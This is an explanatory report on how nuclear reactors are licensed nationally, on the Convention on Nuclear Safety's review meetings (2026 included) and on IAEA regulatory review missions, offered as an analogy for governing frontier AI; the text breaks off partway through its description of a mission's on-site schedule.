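# National nuclear reactor licensing under the Convention on Nuclear Safety and IAEA peer review, and what it suggests for frontier AI

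## How reactors are licensed and why licensing stayed national

A nuclear power plant needs a licence, which is a regulator's legal permission to build or operate it. Every country with such plants issues its own licences, and no international body can grant, refuse or revoke one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an autonomous organisation within the United Nations system founded in 1957, publishes safety standards and sends review teams to states that invite them. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, states report to one another every three years and answer questions about their reports. Everything else, from the choice of a site to an order to shut a reactor down, is decided nationally.

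The operator is the company that holds the licence and runs the plant. It has the prime responsibility for safety, even when it has met every rule. The regulator, or regulatory body, is the national authority that sets safety requirements, grants licences, inspects plants and enforces the rules. In some countries the government signs the licence, relying on the regulator's judgement about safety.

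### One reactor, from site to safety review

The IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* (2026), a draft safety guide for regulators, divides the life of a plant into siting, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. Commissioning means testing the finished plant, first without nuclear fuel and then with it. States may merge or split these stages, and a regulator may add hold points, where work stops until the regulator agrees to the next step. Olkiluoto 3, a 1,600-megawatt reactor operated by Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) on the west coast of Finland, went through a long series of hold points.

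Finnish licensing starts with a political decision. The country's regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK, 2022), describes the procedure in Finland's national report under the Convention. Before a company may apply to build a plant, the Government has to find that the plant is in line with the overall good of society, and Parliament then ratifies or rejects that decision without changing it. The company submits an environmental impact assessment, and STUK provides a preliminary assessment of the company, the candidate designs and the sites. The municipality that would host the plant can veto it.

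The IAEA guide tells regulators to check a site for risks from floods, tsunamis, earthquakes, air traffic and nearby gas pipelines, and to consider the surrounding population and whether emergency services could evacuate it. The regulator should have the power to reject a site on these grounds. If the site is near a border, the neighbouring state is consulted but has no vote on the decision.

A refusal at this stage ends the project. In the round of applications that ran from April 2008 to July 2010, the Finnish Government rejected Fortum's proposal for a third reactor at Loviisa and approved two others, but none of the three plants was built. TVO's Olkiluoto 4 project ended in June 2015, after the Government declined to give the company more time to apply for a construction licence. Fennovoima, the other approved applicant, withdrew in 2022 after ending the contract with its supplier.

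The applicant next files a preliminary safety analysis report on the design. It shows how the plant would behave in each event of its design basis, the set of events that it must be built to withstand, such as a flood of a given height, an earthquake of a given strength, or the failure of a pump. A severe accident is one that goes beyond the design basis and badly damages the reactor core. One occurred at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. Tsunami waves of up to 49 feet (about 15 metres) knocked out all but one of the site's diesel generators, cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors was damaged (Burns 2012, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*).

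Regulators also ask for a probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how often such an accident is expected to occur. The analyst lists the events that could start one, estimates how often each happens per year, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that the systems meant to stop the accident all fail. Adding up these products gives the expected frequency of core damage. As an example with invented numbers, if a plant loses its grid connection once in ten years and the backup power fails in one such case in 10,000, this sequence contributes one core damage accident per 100,000 years.

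Such estimates go wrong most easily in the second factor. If two generators each fail once in a hundred starts, both fail together once in 10,000 starts only if the failures are independent, and a single flood can disable both. The total also leaves out any event the analyst did not list, however likely it is. Finland nonetheless sets a numerical limit in its rules. According to STUK, accidents that release more than 100 terabecquerels of radioactive caesium-137 into the air must have a mean frequency below five in ten million per year for each reactor. That limit is equivalent to one such accident in two million years of operation, which is too rare to check against experience.

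The Government grants a second permission for construction, and neither Parliament nor the municipality has a say at this stage. STUK does not grant construction or operating licences itself, but it says that in practice none would be issued without its statement that the plant meets the safety rules. Amendments to the law in 2015 and 2017 also require the Government to take into account the licence conditions that STUK proposes. Even with a construction licence, each phase of building may begin only after STUK has checked the detailed plans for it. A refusal at this point delays a phase or sends a component back to its maker. At Olkiluoto 3, where construction started in August 2005 according to the industry news agency NucNet, four resident inspectors watched the work.

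TVO applied for the operating licence in April 2016. The application ran to 130,000 pages, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish EPR receives operating licence*. It covered the company's expertise and finances as well as the reactor. STUK's regulatory guides at the time contained around 6,400 requirements, and STUK had operators respond to each one individually. The Government granted the licence on 7 March 2019, valid until the end of 2038.

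Even then TVO could not load fuel without a separate permission from STUK. According to NucNet's *Finland Government Grants Operating Licence For Olkiluoto 3 EPR*, one obstacle was that tests had revealed vibrations in a pipe of the reactor's cooling system, which TVO had to eliminate first. STUK gave the permission on 26 March 2021, according to NordenBladet (2021), more than two years after the licence. Further hold points followed before the first self-sustaining chain reaction and before the reactor could go above 5%, 30% and 60% of its power. A refusal this late in the process delays the operator, which is expensive when a finished plant is standing idle, and that expense puts the regulator under pressure to approve.

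Once a plant is running, the regulator's main tool is the periodic safety review, which Finnish law requires at least every ten years. TVO must submit its first review of Olkiluoto 3 by the end of 2028. The review compares the plant with current knowledge and rules, though an old plant need not meet every new rule. STUK decides case by case what is reasonable, and it has exempted the operating Finnish plants from the requirements on large aircraft crashes. Between reviews, STUK can order an operator to change the plant, reduce its power or shut it down.

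All this depends on effective independence, the regulator's freedom to decide without pressure from those who promote or run nuclear power. In Finland the ministry that makes energy policy also runs the licensing procedure. To guard against this apparent conflict, the law places the regulator, STUK, under the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and bars any ministry from taking over a matter assigned to STUK. Operators pay the full cost of their own oversight (19.7 million euros in 2021), so the regulator's inspection budget does not compete with other public spending. This account comes from STUK itself, and such legal guarantees are tested only when a government badly wants a plant that the regulator has doubts about.

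Each state also chooses how to divide these powers, and two neighbours, Finland and Estonia, are now moving in opposite directions without needing anyone else's consent. Helsinki Times' *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law* describes a Finnish draft that would end Parliament's vote on new plants and leave the decision to the cabinet. NucNet's *New bill aims to strengthen Nordic country's position for new reactors* reports that the Government has since submitted a bill to amend the act. Estonia, which has no nuclear plants, passed its first nuclear energy act in June 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Estonia's Parliament passes new nuclear energy law*, members added a requirement that parliament approve any decision to build, and the new regulator starts work on 1 January 2027.

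### What the IAEA may do

Article III of the IAEA's Statute, a treaty, sets the limits of the agency's powers. The agency may write safety standards, which are mandatory for its own operations and for projects it assists. Otherwise, Article III.A.6 lets it apply them only "at the request of a State, to any of that State's activities" in atomic energy, and Article III.D requires it to respect the sovereign rights of states. Many governments have copied the standards into their own law, but the Statute doesn't require them to.

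The agency once had somewhat more authority over safety on paper. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, a 1997 law review study by Washington, describes a 1960 document that let the agency sign agreements under which a state receiving its help would file safety reports and, in some circumstances, admit safety inspectors. No uninvited safety inspection ever took place. In 1976 the agency rewrote the document and replaced the word "inspections" with "safety missions". The new text still allowed missions on the agency's own initiative, but two decades later there had not been one. This was partly because the agency worried that involvement in safety controls would make it morally, perhaps legally, liable for an accident. It also had little leverage over a state once it had delivered its assistance.

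Safeguards, the checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, work differently. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without such weapons have bound themselves to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and each signs an agreement with the IAEA to that effect. Inspectors then visit the facilities, compare the state's records with the material there, review data from the agency's own instruments and cameras, and report their findings. The IAEA can therefore enter a reactor building under a binding agreement to count the fuel, but it needs the state's invitation to review safety equipment such as the emergency generators.

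Washington explains the difference mainly by what governments feared. Diverted plutonium threatened other countries from the start, whereas reactor safety looked like a domestic matter because few accidents before 1979 had mattered to anyone abroad. If that is right, states accepted international inspection where they saw another state's failure as a danger to themselves, and nothing inherent in nuclear plants ruled it out.

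### From Chernobyl to the treaty of 1994

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take charge of all phases of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, and reactor safety developed country by country. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to a modest change. The IAEA began collecting reports of malfunctions from plants around the world, and in 1982 it set up reviews, by invitation, of how individual plants are operated.

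On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Although it was about 250 miles from the nearest foreign border, its fallout spread far into Europe. The IAEA's governing board set up drafting groups in May, and two conventions were ready by September. One requires a state to give early notification of an accident whose effects may cross its borders, and the other arranges assistance in a nuclear emergency. According to Washington, fifty-one countries signed within hours of the texts' approval. The notification convention took effect that October and the assistance convention the following February. Only a few years earlier, when experts drew up guidelines on both subjects, governments would not accept anything binding.

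Both conventions deal with what happens after an accident. Neither addressed whether the Chernobyl reactor should have been licensed. According to Washington, a reactor of its type could never have been licensed in the West. The Soviet Union and its allies nevertheless announced that they would continue with nuclear power, making only modest changes to reactors of that type. Requests for the IAEA's plant reviews rose steeply, although the reviews remained voluntary. The agency carried out 13 between 1983 and 1986, and at least one a month after Chernobyl.

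Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety on 17 June 1994 to fill this gap, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. It obliges each state to have a licensing system and a regulator, and to keep that regulator's functions separate from those of bodies that promote or use nuclear energy. Burns observes that the treaty states such duties only in general terms and relies on peer review as the incentive to meet them. The preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant and commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards.

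### Why there is no international licence

An international licence, or at least a binding technical code, was the obvious alternative. Chernobyl was the best argument for it, because the people under the fallout had no say in the decision to run the reactor and received none of its electricity. There was also a commercial argument, since American utilities had cancelled or indefinitely deferred more than a hundred planned plants, and some in the industry hoped that international rules would restore the public's trust in national rules.

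Governments objected on grounds of sovereignty. They argued that how much risk to accept depends on a country's economy, its industry and its need for power, and that only a national government can weigh these. Armenia, for example, closed its Medzamor plant in 1989, after an earthquake, and later reopened it because the country was desperately short of energy. An international regulator would have had to either deny Armenians that electricity or approve a plant of a design that some considered the most dangerous in the world. The weakness of the argument is that Armenia's neighbours shared the risk but had no say in the decision.

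A second reason licensing stayed national was to keep responsibility undivided. If an outside body approves a plant, the operator and the national regulator can both point to that approval when something breaks. This objection is serious because a licence in practice involves hundreds of decisions over decades, and whoever makes them needs staff on site and the power to stop work. Finland's regulator, STUK, had 117 staff in its reactor department at the end of 2021, for five reactors. The IAEA had no comparable capacity to license reactors worldwide. The objection is weaker against a narrower power, such as an international right to veto a plant that falls below some minimum standard.

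Differences between reactors also kept licensing national. American and European reactors differed in construction, operation and regulation, and it was hard to prove one approach safer than another. Older plants could not fully meet newer standards, though good operating procedures can often make up for a weakness in design. A single code would have either ruled out many plants or exempted them. Standard designs sold in several countries have since weakened the objection to a single code, and the IAEA guide now lets a regulator draw on another regulator's review as long as it makes its own decision. Even so, when five regulators recently examined a Finnish small reactor design together, each applied its own national requirements and none was bound by the outcome, according to World Nuclear News' *International safety review of Finnish SMR design completed*.

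Some critics also warned that states would agree only on a weak international standard, and that it would weaken strict national ones. This seems the least convincing of the objections. A minimum standard does not stop any country from doing better, and the reactors that worried Europe most might have failed even a low one. Enforcement was a harder problem. The IAEA exists to spread nuclear power as well as to make it safe, and these aims can conflict because safety features can multiply the capital cost of a plant. In 1996 an American Bar Association committee report suggested that safety might need its own international agency, but states never created one.

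None of this showed that national licensing is safer than international licensing would have been. Washington thought a direct challenge to state regulation highly unlikely, and the obligations in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety went about as far as states would accept.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses a similar problem because a model built under one country's rules can do harm in another. Nuclear licensing raises the question of whether it would be enough for each state to license its own AI developers, if foreign regulators could examine and criticise its work but not overrule it.

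## What the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires and how its review meetings work

Foreign regulators question a country's nuclear licensing mainly through the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In April 2026 it bound 98 contracting parties, made up of 97 states and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The contracting parties' *Summary Report* (2026) counts 37 parties with nuclear power plants, including plants under construction and plants permanently shut down.

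### The duties

The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) covers land-based civil nuclear power plants and the facilities on the same site that handle their radioactive material. It does not cover research reactors, military reactors or reactors on ships. New reactor types have made its scope less certain, and in 2026 the parties agreed to look for a way to discuss which of them the treaty should cover.

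Article 7 requires each party to set national safety requirements, prohibit operating a plant without a licence, inspect plants, and have the power to suspend, change or revoke a licence. Finland's procedure, with its hold points and thousands of requirements, goes well beyond this. A much less detailed procedure would also comply, because the treaty does not specify how a regulator should examine an application or what would justify a refusal.

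Article 8 requires the state to separate the regulator from promoters of nuclear energy and to give the regulator "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". It does not specify how many inspectors are adequate or who may dismiss the head of the regulator. Article 9 requires the state to ensure that the operator meets its prime responsibility for safety.

Article 14 requires comprehensive safety assessments before a plant is commissioned and throughout its life. These assessments must account for operating experience and significant new safety information. Finland's periodic safety review is one way to meet this requirement, but the treaty sets no interval between assessments.

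Article 17, on siting, requires "appropriate procedures" for evaluating everything about a site that could affect safety, and for repeating the evaluation as necessary. If an accident would be likely to affect a neighbouring party, the state planning the plant must consult it and, on request, supply the information it needs to make its own assessment. Because these duties are all procedural, a regulator could follow every step and still accept an estimate of the worst possible flood that was far too low, and other states would find it hard to show a breach.

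Article 18 requires a plant's design to include several layers of protection (defence in depth) and to use technology proven by experience, testing or analysis. It does not specify how large a release the design must prevent, and a Swiss attempt to amend the article after Fukushima failed. Article 19 requires the first permission to operate to be based on a safety analysis and on tests showing that the finished plant matches its design. After that, the state must ensure that operators stay within set limits, report significant incidents to the regulator and act on lessons from operating experience.

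Article 6 covers plants that already existed when a state joined, including the Soviet designs that had prompted the treaty. The state had to review them as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a plant cannot be made safe enough, the state "should", rather than "shall", carry out plans to shut it down as soon as practically possible. The timing may take into account "the whole energy context", the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic impact. On those terms, a country as short of energy as Armenia was in the 1990s could keep an old reactor running for a long time. Still, no other article calls for a state to plan the closure of a plant that it cannot make safe enough.

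Articles 6 to 19 contain no numerical limits. Finland set its own limit on caesium releases, and a country without one can still comply fully. The general wording let states with very different reactors accept the same text in 1994, and it has not gone out of date as designs changed. For detail, the preamble refers to international safety guidelines, which in practice are the IAEA safety standards. But the general wording would also make it hard for peers to establish a clear breach by any country with a nuclear law and a working regulator, whatever the condition of its plants.

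### No inspection and no penalty

In the preamble, the parties call the treaty an "incentive Convention", meaning it relies on reporting and peer pressure, without inspection or sanctions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, notes that the treaty has no provisions for verification. The other parties read a state's own account of its compliance and ask questions about it, but they have no right to enter a plant or open the regulator's files to check the answers.

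Under Article 29, parties that disagree about how to interpret or apply the treaty must consult one another within a meeting of the parties. The treaty does not provide for a court or arbitrator if they still disagree, or for fines, suspension or expulsion.

Even a clear breach of the Convention has few consequences. Article 5 requires each party to submit a national report on its own compliance before every review meeting. According to the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2023) and its 2026 successor, Libya submitted none in the last three cycles, and Angola, Benin, Bolivia and Congo submitted none in the last two. All five are still parties, and Libya and Angola sent delegates to the 2026 meeting.

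The parties have also collectively missed the deadline in Article 21, which allows no more than three years between review meetings. Because of the pandemic, they held none between 2017 and 2023. They then set the next meeting for slightly more than three years later and agreed that this should not create a precedent.

Public involvement could still make peer pressure work, but the treaty restricts what the public can learn. Article 27 makes the debates at review meetings confidential and allows states to protect commercial and security information. Article 25 requires the parties to adopt a summary of each meeting by consensus and publish it. A parliament can therefore learn which broad subjects came up, but not what foreign regulators concluded about its own country unless that country publishes their findings.

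### One review cycle, with France as the example

The parties have written guidelines to supplement the treaty's brief rules on review, and have revised them nine times. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) describe the steps of a review cycle. The ninth revision, which the IAEA issued in Chinese as *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), changed some of those steps in time for the 2026 meeting. France's regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), has published an account of how it went through the cycle.

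A cycle begins about 19 months before the review meeting, when the parties elect officers and divide into country groups, in which each party presents its national report and takes questions on it. For the 10th meeting the parties formed seven groups. Under the 2025 rules, the secretariat first sorts countries into four categories: those with large nuclear programmes, those with small programmes, those that plan plants or volunteer to report in more depth, and those with no programme that choose to report the minimum. It then draws lots within each category so that every group has a mixture. If three of the seven countries with the most reactors land in one group, the draw starts again.

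Each group has a chair, a vice-chair, a coordinator who sorts the questions, and a rapporteur who writes up the findings. None of them may come from a country in the group. Under the 2023 guidelines, the rapporteur should know international safety standards, be able to summarise rapidly in writing, and "be tactful". The IAEA arranges the meeting and circulates the documents, but the parties judge the reports themselves.

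National reports are due seven and a half months before the meeting, which in the 10th cycle meant 1 September 2025. The guidelines describe the report as a self-assessment that should cover each treaty obligation and what the country has done about earlier findings. They also encourage operators to take part. According to ASNR's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the authority submitted France's report on 28 August, with contributions from government authorities and reactor operators, including Électricité de France (EDF). In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, prepared the report together, according to the title page of the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Operators know their plants best, but they have no obvious interest in saying that their regulator is too lenient.

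For the next three and a half months, every party may use a restricted website to post written questions about any other party's report. ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) describes how ASNR staff, mainly from regional divisions, read foreign reports and drafted questions and comments for more than 80 countries. France received more than 240 questions, nearly four times the average for a national report. ASNR's departments and the French operators wrote the answers, which were due by 16 March 2026.

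The rapporteur then drafts a country review report for each member of the group and uploads it two weeks before the meeting, so much of the assessment is written before the session begins. At the session, the country gives a short presentation, answers the questions it has already received and takes more. Parties from other groups may join in if they submitted questions on that country's report; otherwise they may only watch.

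France was reviewed on 17 April 2026. A deputy head of ASNR presented the framework for reactor safety and the progress made, and an EDF executive gave the operator's view. The discussion covered periodic safety reviews, staff skills and the reform of nuclear oversight in France.

At the end the group agrees on the country review report by consensus. Four labels mark its findings, with these definitions in the guidelines:

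- A challenge is a difficult issue for the country, which may be a demanding task beyond its daily work or a weakness that it needs to correct.
- A suggestion is an area for improvement, where the country needs to act in order to meet its obligations under the Convention better.
- An area of good performance is a policy or practice that deserves praise as a significant accomplishment for that country, even if others already do the same.
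- A good practice is a new or revised measure that contributes significantly to safety, has worked in at least one country, is not yet widespread, and could be of use to others.

The group credited France with one good practice, the nuclear industry's plan to meet its future need for skilled staff, and nine areas of good performance. One of the nine was the use of artificial intelligence to review the letters that follow inspections. Another, in ASNR's English wording, was "the promotion of new reactors", through early examination of innovative small designs. This is odd praise under a treaty that separates regulation from promotion, although the phrase may only be a clumsy translation.

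ASNR also lists two "key issues", which appear to be France's challenges: the need to review several applications for construction licences at once, and ASNR's position on running existing reactors beyond 60 years. Both are demanding tasks that France already knew about, not criticisms of what it has done. ASNR describes no finding on the reform of French oversight, and an outsider cannot tell whether the group had no objection to the reform or could not agree on one.

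In the second week, the rapporteurs present each country's results to all the parties, and each country may respond. The parties then adopt the summary report. It can publicly embarrass a government by naming countries that failed to send a report or attend, but under the guidelines it may not name the country behind a safety finding. On extreme weather, for instance, the 2026 summary records only that the parties saw a need to take changing conditions into account in their safety assessments.

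Reaching consensus also takes time. ASNR reports that much of the discussion of the 2026 draft concerned Ukraine. Euratom and European states had condemned Russia's claim to the Zaporizhzhia plant in the EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

France will have to report on its challenges before the next meeting, in April 2029. This follow-up is the closest the process comes to enforcement, because a country that has done nothing must either admit it to other regulators or avoid the subject in front of them. But the drawing of lots will have placed France in a different group by then, so most of the people questioning it will be new to its case.

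The 2025 guidelines may also have made country review reports slightly less critical. The 2023 version required each report to highlight "any areas of concern". The 2025 version lists more items that the report should contain but omits that phrase. A group can still record a weakness as a challenge, so the change may make little practical difference.

### Who took part in 2026

The 10th review meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. The table compares it with the 2023 meeting, which combined the 8th and 9th meetings after the pandemic. The 2023 figures for reports and questions are from the 9th cycle.

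| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting parties | 91 | 98 |
| Parties present | 81 | 87 |
| Parties that submitted no national report | 8 | 13 |
| Parties that submitted their report late | 9 | 11 |
| Parties that asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions | 5,112 | 5,481 |
| Questions answered on time | 4,896 | 5,246 |
| Questions answered late | 144 | 156 |
| Questions never answered | 72 | 79 |
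| Reports public on the IAEA website by the meeting | 12 | 12 |
| Good practices | 15 | 22 |
| Areas of good performance | 241 | 207 |
| Challenges | 201 | 164 |
| Suggestions | 61 | 57 |

Eight of the 87 parties present in 2026 gave no presentation, so the groups reviewed 79 countries in person. Parties answered about 96% of questions on time at both meetings, and roughly a third of the parties asked none.

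None of the 11 absent parties or the 13 that sent no report has ever had a power reactor. They include Bolivia, Cambodia, Mali and Lebanon. All 37 parties with plants submitted a report, attended and presented, so the meeting was close to a complete review of existing reactors in the states that belong to the treaty.

Four of the 37 fell short in some other way. China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets and is building more reactors than any other country, submitted its report late. This left other countries less time to read it before the deadline for questions. Mexico, which runs two reactors, asked no questions. Kazakhstan, which closed its only power reactor in 1999 and plans to build new ones, also asked none.

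Bangladesh is the most worrying of the four. It is building its first plant, and it was one of three parties, with Lebanon and Tunisia, that did not respond to their written questions. Lebanon and Tunisia had submitted no report, so most of the 79 unanswered questions were probably addressed to Bangladesh. It had also missed its own country group session in 2023. The IAEA argues in its *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) that access to other countries' experience is particularly helpful to those just starting a nuclear programme. Yet peer pressure did not get Bangladesh to respond at the stage when its regulator had most to learn. Not all newcomers have this problem, since Egypt and Türkiye are also building their first plants and both reported on time and responded to their questions.

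It matters less when countries without reactors ask no questions, but they still miss a chance to learn about a risk they did not choose. They may lie downwind of a neighbour's plant, and the treaty requires them to prepare emergency plans if an accident there would affect them. Of the 61 parties without plants, 30 asked at least one question in 2026. Many of the others presumably have nobody who could assess a foreign reactor's safety case.

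Participation has become less complete as more countries have joined the treaty. In the 8th cycle, four parties submitted no report and 24 asked no questions. Those numbers rose to eight and 30 in the 9th cycle, then to 13 and 33 in the 10th. Seven countries joined between the last two meetings, and five of them asked no questions, which more than accounts for the latest rise in parties asking none. Only one of the seven, Liberia, failed to submit a report, so new members don't explain most of the rise in missing reports. The 2025 guidelines let a country without a nuclear programme report on little more than its emergency plans, but 13 parties still submitted nothing.

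Fewer figures are available for older meetings. The first took place in April 1999, and the parties then met every three years up to the seventh meeting, in 2017, for which the IAEA counted national reports from 79 countries. After that meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*, all parties' reports became public for the first time. The secretariat now publishes each national report within 90 days after a meeting unless the country objects.

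People outside government cannot suggest questions about a report that is published after the meeting. Most parties had put their reports on their regulators' websites before the 2023 meeting, but the corresponding sentence in the 2026 summary mentions only "some". The United States had its report on the IAEA website in time for the 2023 meeting. The NRC finished the next report in August 2025 but did not publish it until May 2026, after that year's meeting.

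### Politeness, crowding and candour

The meetings could be criticized for being too polite to expose a bad regulator, and for having too many participants to examine a good one properly. The rules give some support to the first criticism. Findings need consensus, and the country under review is a member of the group, so it can apparently block a finding about itself. According to the guidelines, in many cases the country has already identified its own challenges, and the group mostly confirms them. In 2026 the groups awarded 229 commendations (good practices and areas of good performance) and 221 challenges and suggestions. This nearly even split could be fair, but a regulator with serious problems could still collect several commendations and show them to its parliament.

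Defenders of confidentiality argue that it makes people more honest. The IAEA's booklet states the purpose as "open and frank discussions" based on mutual trust and respect. The argument is reasonable, because a regulator who tells a public meeting that the ministry has cut the inspection budget, or that an operator is hiding problems, will face consequences at home. In a closed meeting, the same regulator can ask colleagues abroad how they dealt with such problems. The parties take confidentiality seriously enough that in 2023 they refused to add video links to the group sessions, after a technical study had found that the links were feasible but would put it at risk. The links could have helped delegations that cannot afford two weeks in Vienna.

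It is hard to tell whether the sessions are candid. The parties described them as "lively and frank" in both 2023 and 2026, but that is their own assessment. In 2023 they invited two outside observers, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but neither attended.

The written questions and answers offer a partial test of whether publication discourages frank exchange, because some countries publish them. The NRC published its answers to other countries' questions in the 7th cycle, and several countries did the same in 2023. Parties asked more questions in 2026 than in 2023. Publication may have made some answers less substantive. The 2023 summary reports that some of the answers that arrived on time had no technical substance, but it does not say which countries gave them or whether those countries publish their answers.

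The case for confidentiality is therefore stronger for the spoken debate than for the country review report. The country concerned has agreed to the report's contents by the time the group adopts it, so keeping it confidential does little to protect candour. ASNR published France's main findings within two weeks of the meeting. If every country had to do the same, people in each country could ask why the same challenge was still open three years later, and nobody would have to reveal who said what in the debate.

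The parties concede that the meetings are crowded. With 79 presentations in seven groups over five days, each group heard between two and three countries a day. One group, chaired by an ASNR commissioner, had 14 members, including Canada, Ukraine and Romania, which all run reactors. Even a three-hour session for France would have allowed only 45 seconds for each of its 240 questions. Written answers reduce what the session has to cover, but a session of this length cannot test a safety analysis. Finland's regulator spent almost three years on the application for a single operating licence. At best, foreign regulators can notice that a country lacks a regulatory power or practice that others have, or that it has left an old problem unresolved.

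Anna Bradford, director of the IAEA's division for nuclear installation safety, says in the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety* that the growing membership "poses logistical and resource challenges". The parties held an extraordinary meeting on 3 and 4 September 2024 to address this. According to the IAEA's *Third Extraordinary Meeting of the Contracting Parties*, the aim was a long-term balance between effectiveness and efficiency. The parties shortened the sessions and introduced checklists to help the groups award their labels consistently.

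The results were mixed. Sessions in 2026 generally finished on time, but the parties still called the timetable "already congested" and expected it to get worse if more states joined. As in 2023, different groups evaluated countries by different methods. A country's evaluation therefore depends partly on which group it was assigned to, so the fall in challenges from 201 to 164 is not evidence that plants became safer.

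A better argument for the process is the work it requires before the meeting. To write a national report, a regulator has to review every obligation, gather evidence from operators and ministries, and state what it has not yet fixed, knowing that specialists abroad will read it. Mikuláš Turner, Slovakia's contact for the Convention, told the IAEA that a thorough self-assessment was an important part of the process and that combining it with peer review led to improvements. He has an interest in the process, but his claim is plausible for a conscientious regulator. A regulator that wants to conceal a weakness, however, can leave it out of the report, and its peers will then learn of it only from other sources.

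The parties have tried to assess how well the review process works by surveying themselves. At the 2017 meeting they requested a survey on whether recent changes to the process had been effective. It took place in 2020, and at their organisational meeting in 2021 they saw no need to repeat it for 2023. In April 2026 they ordered a new survey on how effective the process is, focusing on the changes made during the 10th cycle. The president and vice-presidents of the meeting are to conduct it, and the decision sets no date for the results. Such a survey can show whether regulators found the shorter sessions workable, but not whether the reviews made any plant safer. To find that out, someone would have to trace individual findings in the country review reports to changes in regulation or at the plants, and only the parties can read most of those reports.

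## How an IAEA team examines a national regulator

In an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, a team of foreign regulators and IAEA staff visits a country, usually for nine to 15 days. The team compares the state's laws and its regulator's work with the IAEA safety standards, which are far more detailed than the articles of the Convention. Missions also allow more time than the Convention's review meetings in Vienna, where foreign regulators spend a few hours on each country. The IAEA began offering these missions in 2006, in place of several narrower reviews. The current rules are in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018).

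### From the invitation to the team's arrival

A mission starts with a formal request from a government, usually two to three years before the visit. The IAEA can send a state a draft proposal and recommend that it request a mission, but the state may ignore the recommendation. Governments are legally obliged to invite such reviews only in the European Union.

A full mission covers ten modules. Four deal with the framework: the duties of government, the state's international obligations, the regulator's responsibilities and its management system. Five deal with the regulator's daily work of granting licences and other permissions, assessing applicants' submissions, inspecting, enforcing and writing regulations. The tenth is emergency preparedness. The host and the team also discuss policy questions, most of which the host selects. Because the modules apply to every use of radiation, in hospitals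 as well as reactors, a mission may involve many authorities. The British mission of October 2019 covered 15 regulatory bodies in 11 days, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes first full-scope IRRS mission to the UK* (2019).

The host may ask to leave out an agency or a type of facility. The IAEA then calls the visit a limited-scope mission, unless the omission is minor.

The regulator next assesses itself. It uses an IAEA software tool to answer questions on each module, covering both whether a rule exists and whether anyone applies it. It then analyses the answers and draws up an initial plan to fix the weaknesses it finds. The guidelines allow nine months or longer for this. The IAEA's *Updated Self-assessment Tool Helps Countries Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety* reports that the agency shortened the questionnaire after hearing from regulators, which suggests that they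 found the work burdensome.

The self-assessment matters because the mission is meant to verify it. Reviewers start with the weaknesses the host has admitted and have only a few days to find others. The complete file, with the main laws translated into English, must reach the IAEA at least two months before the visit. If the file is too poor to review, the agency can postpone the mission as a last resort, which is about the only leverage it has over a careless host.

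Six to nine months before the mission, the team leader and an IAEA coordinator spend about two days with the regulator, normally at its headquarters. They check the progress of the self-assessment, agree on the policy topics and discuss which sites to visit. The two sides then sign terms of reference that fix the scope, the dates and the confidentiality of the report.

This preparatory meeting also covers funding, because the guidelines do not specify who pays. The IAEA estimates the cost, accepts funds from outside its regular budget, and afterwards sends an invoice or returns the balance. This suggests that the host, or a donor on its behalf, usually pays. The host also arranges translation, interpreters, offices and local transport.

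The IAEA selects the team in consultation with the host. A senior regulator leads it, and nobody from the host country may join. Most teams have 12 to 21 experts, and ideally at least half of the reviewers have been on an earlier mission. A recent mission to China had 20 senior regulators from 17 countries, including France, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, along with four IAEA staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*. Reviewers send in their first impressions of the file at least two weeks before they travel, and the IAEA encourages them to start drafting the report then.

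### Thirteen days on site

The IAEA's model schedule runs from a Sunday to the Friday of the following week. On the first afternoon the reviewers compare their impressions of the file. On Monday morning they meet the regulator's managers and government officials, and interviews begin after lunch. The interviews continue on Tuesday, when the team's leaders may also visit a ministry. That evening one group leaves for a nuclear power plant, which it visits on Wednesday. The reviewers must hand in their preliminary findings by late Wednesday afternoon. They hold further interviews and the policy discussions on Thursday and Friday. Apart from one day off, they spend the rest of the mission writing the report and discussing it with the host.

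Interviews and observation therefore take up at most four and a half of the 13 days. For a team of 12 to 21 people, that is 54 to 95 working days in total, spread over every use of radiation in the country.

The reviewers gather evidence from documents, interviews and direct observation. They interview the regulator's staff, officials in ministries, the technical organisations that advise the regulator, and the companies it regulates. At a plant they watch the regulator's inspectors at work but do not inspect anything themselves. The IAEA wants the plant's staff to know in advance that the team has not come to review them.

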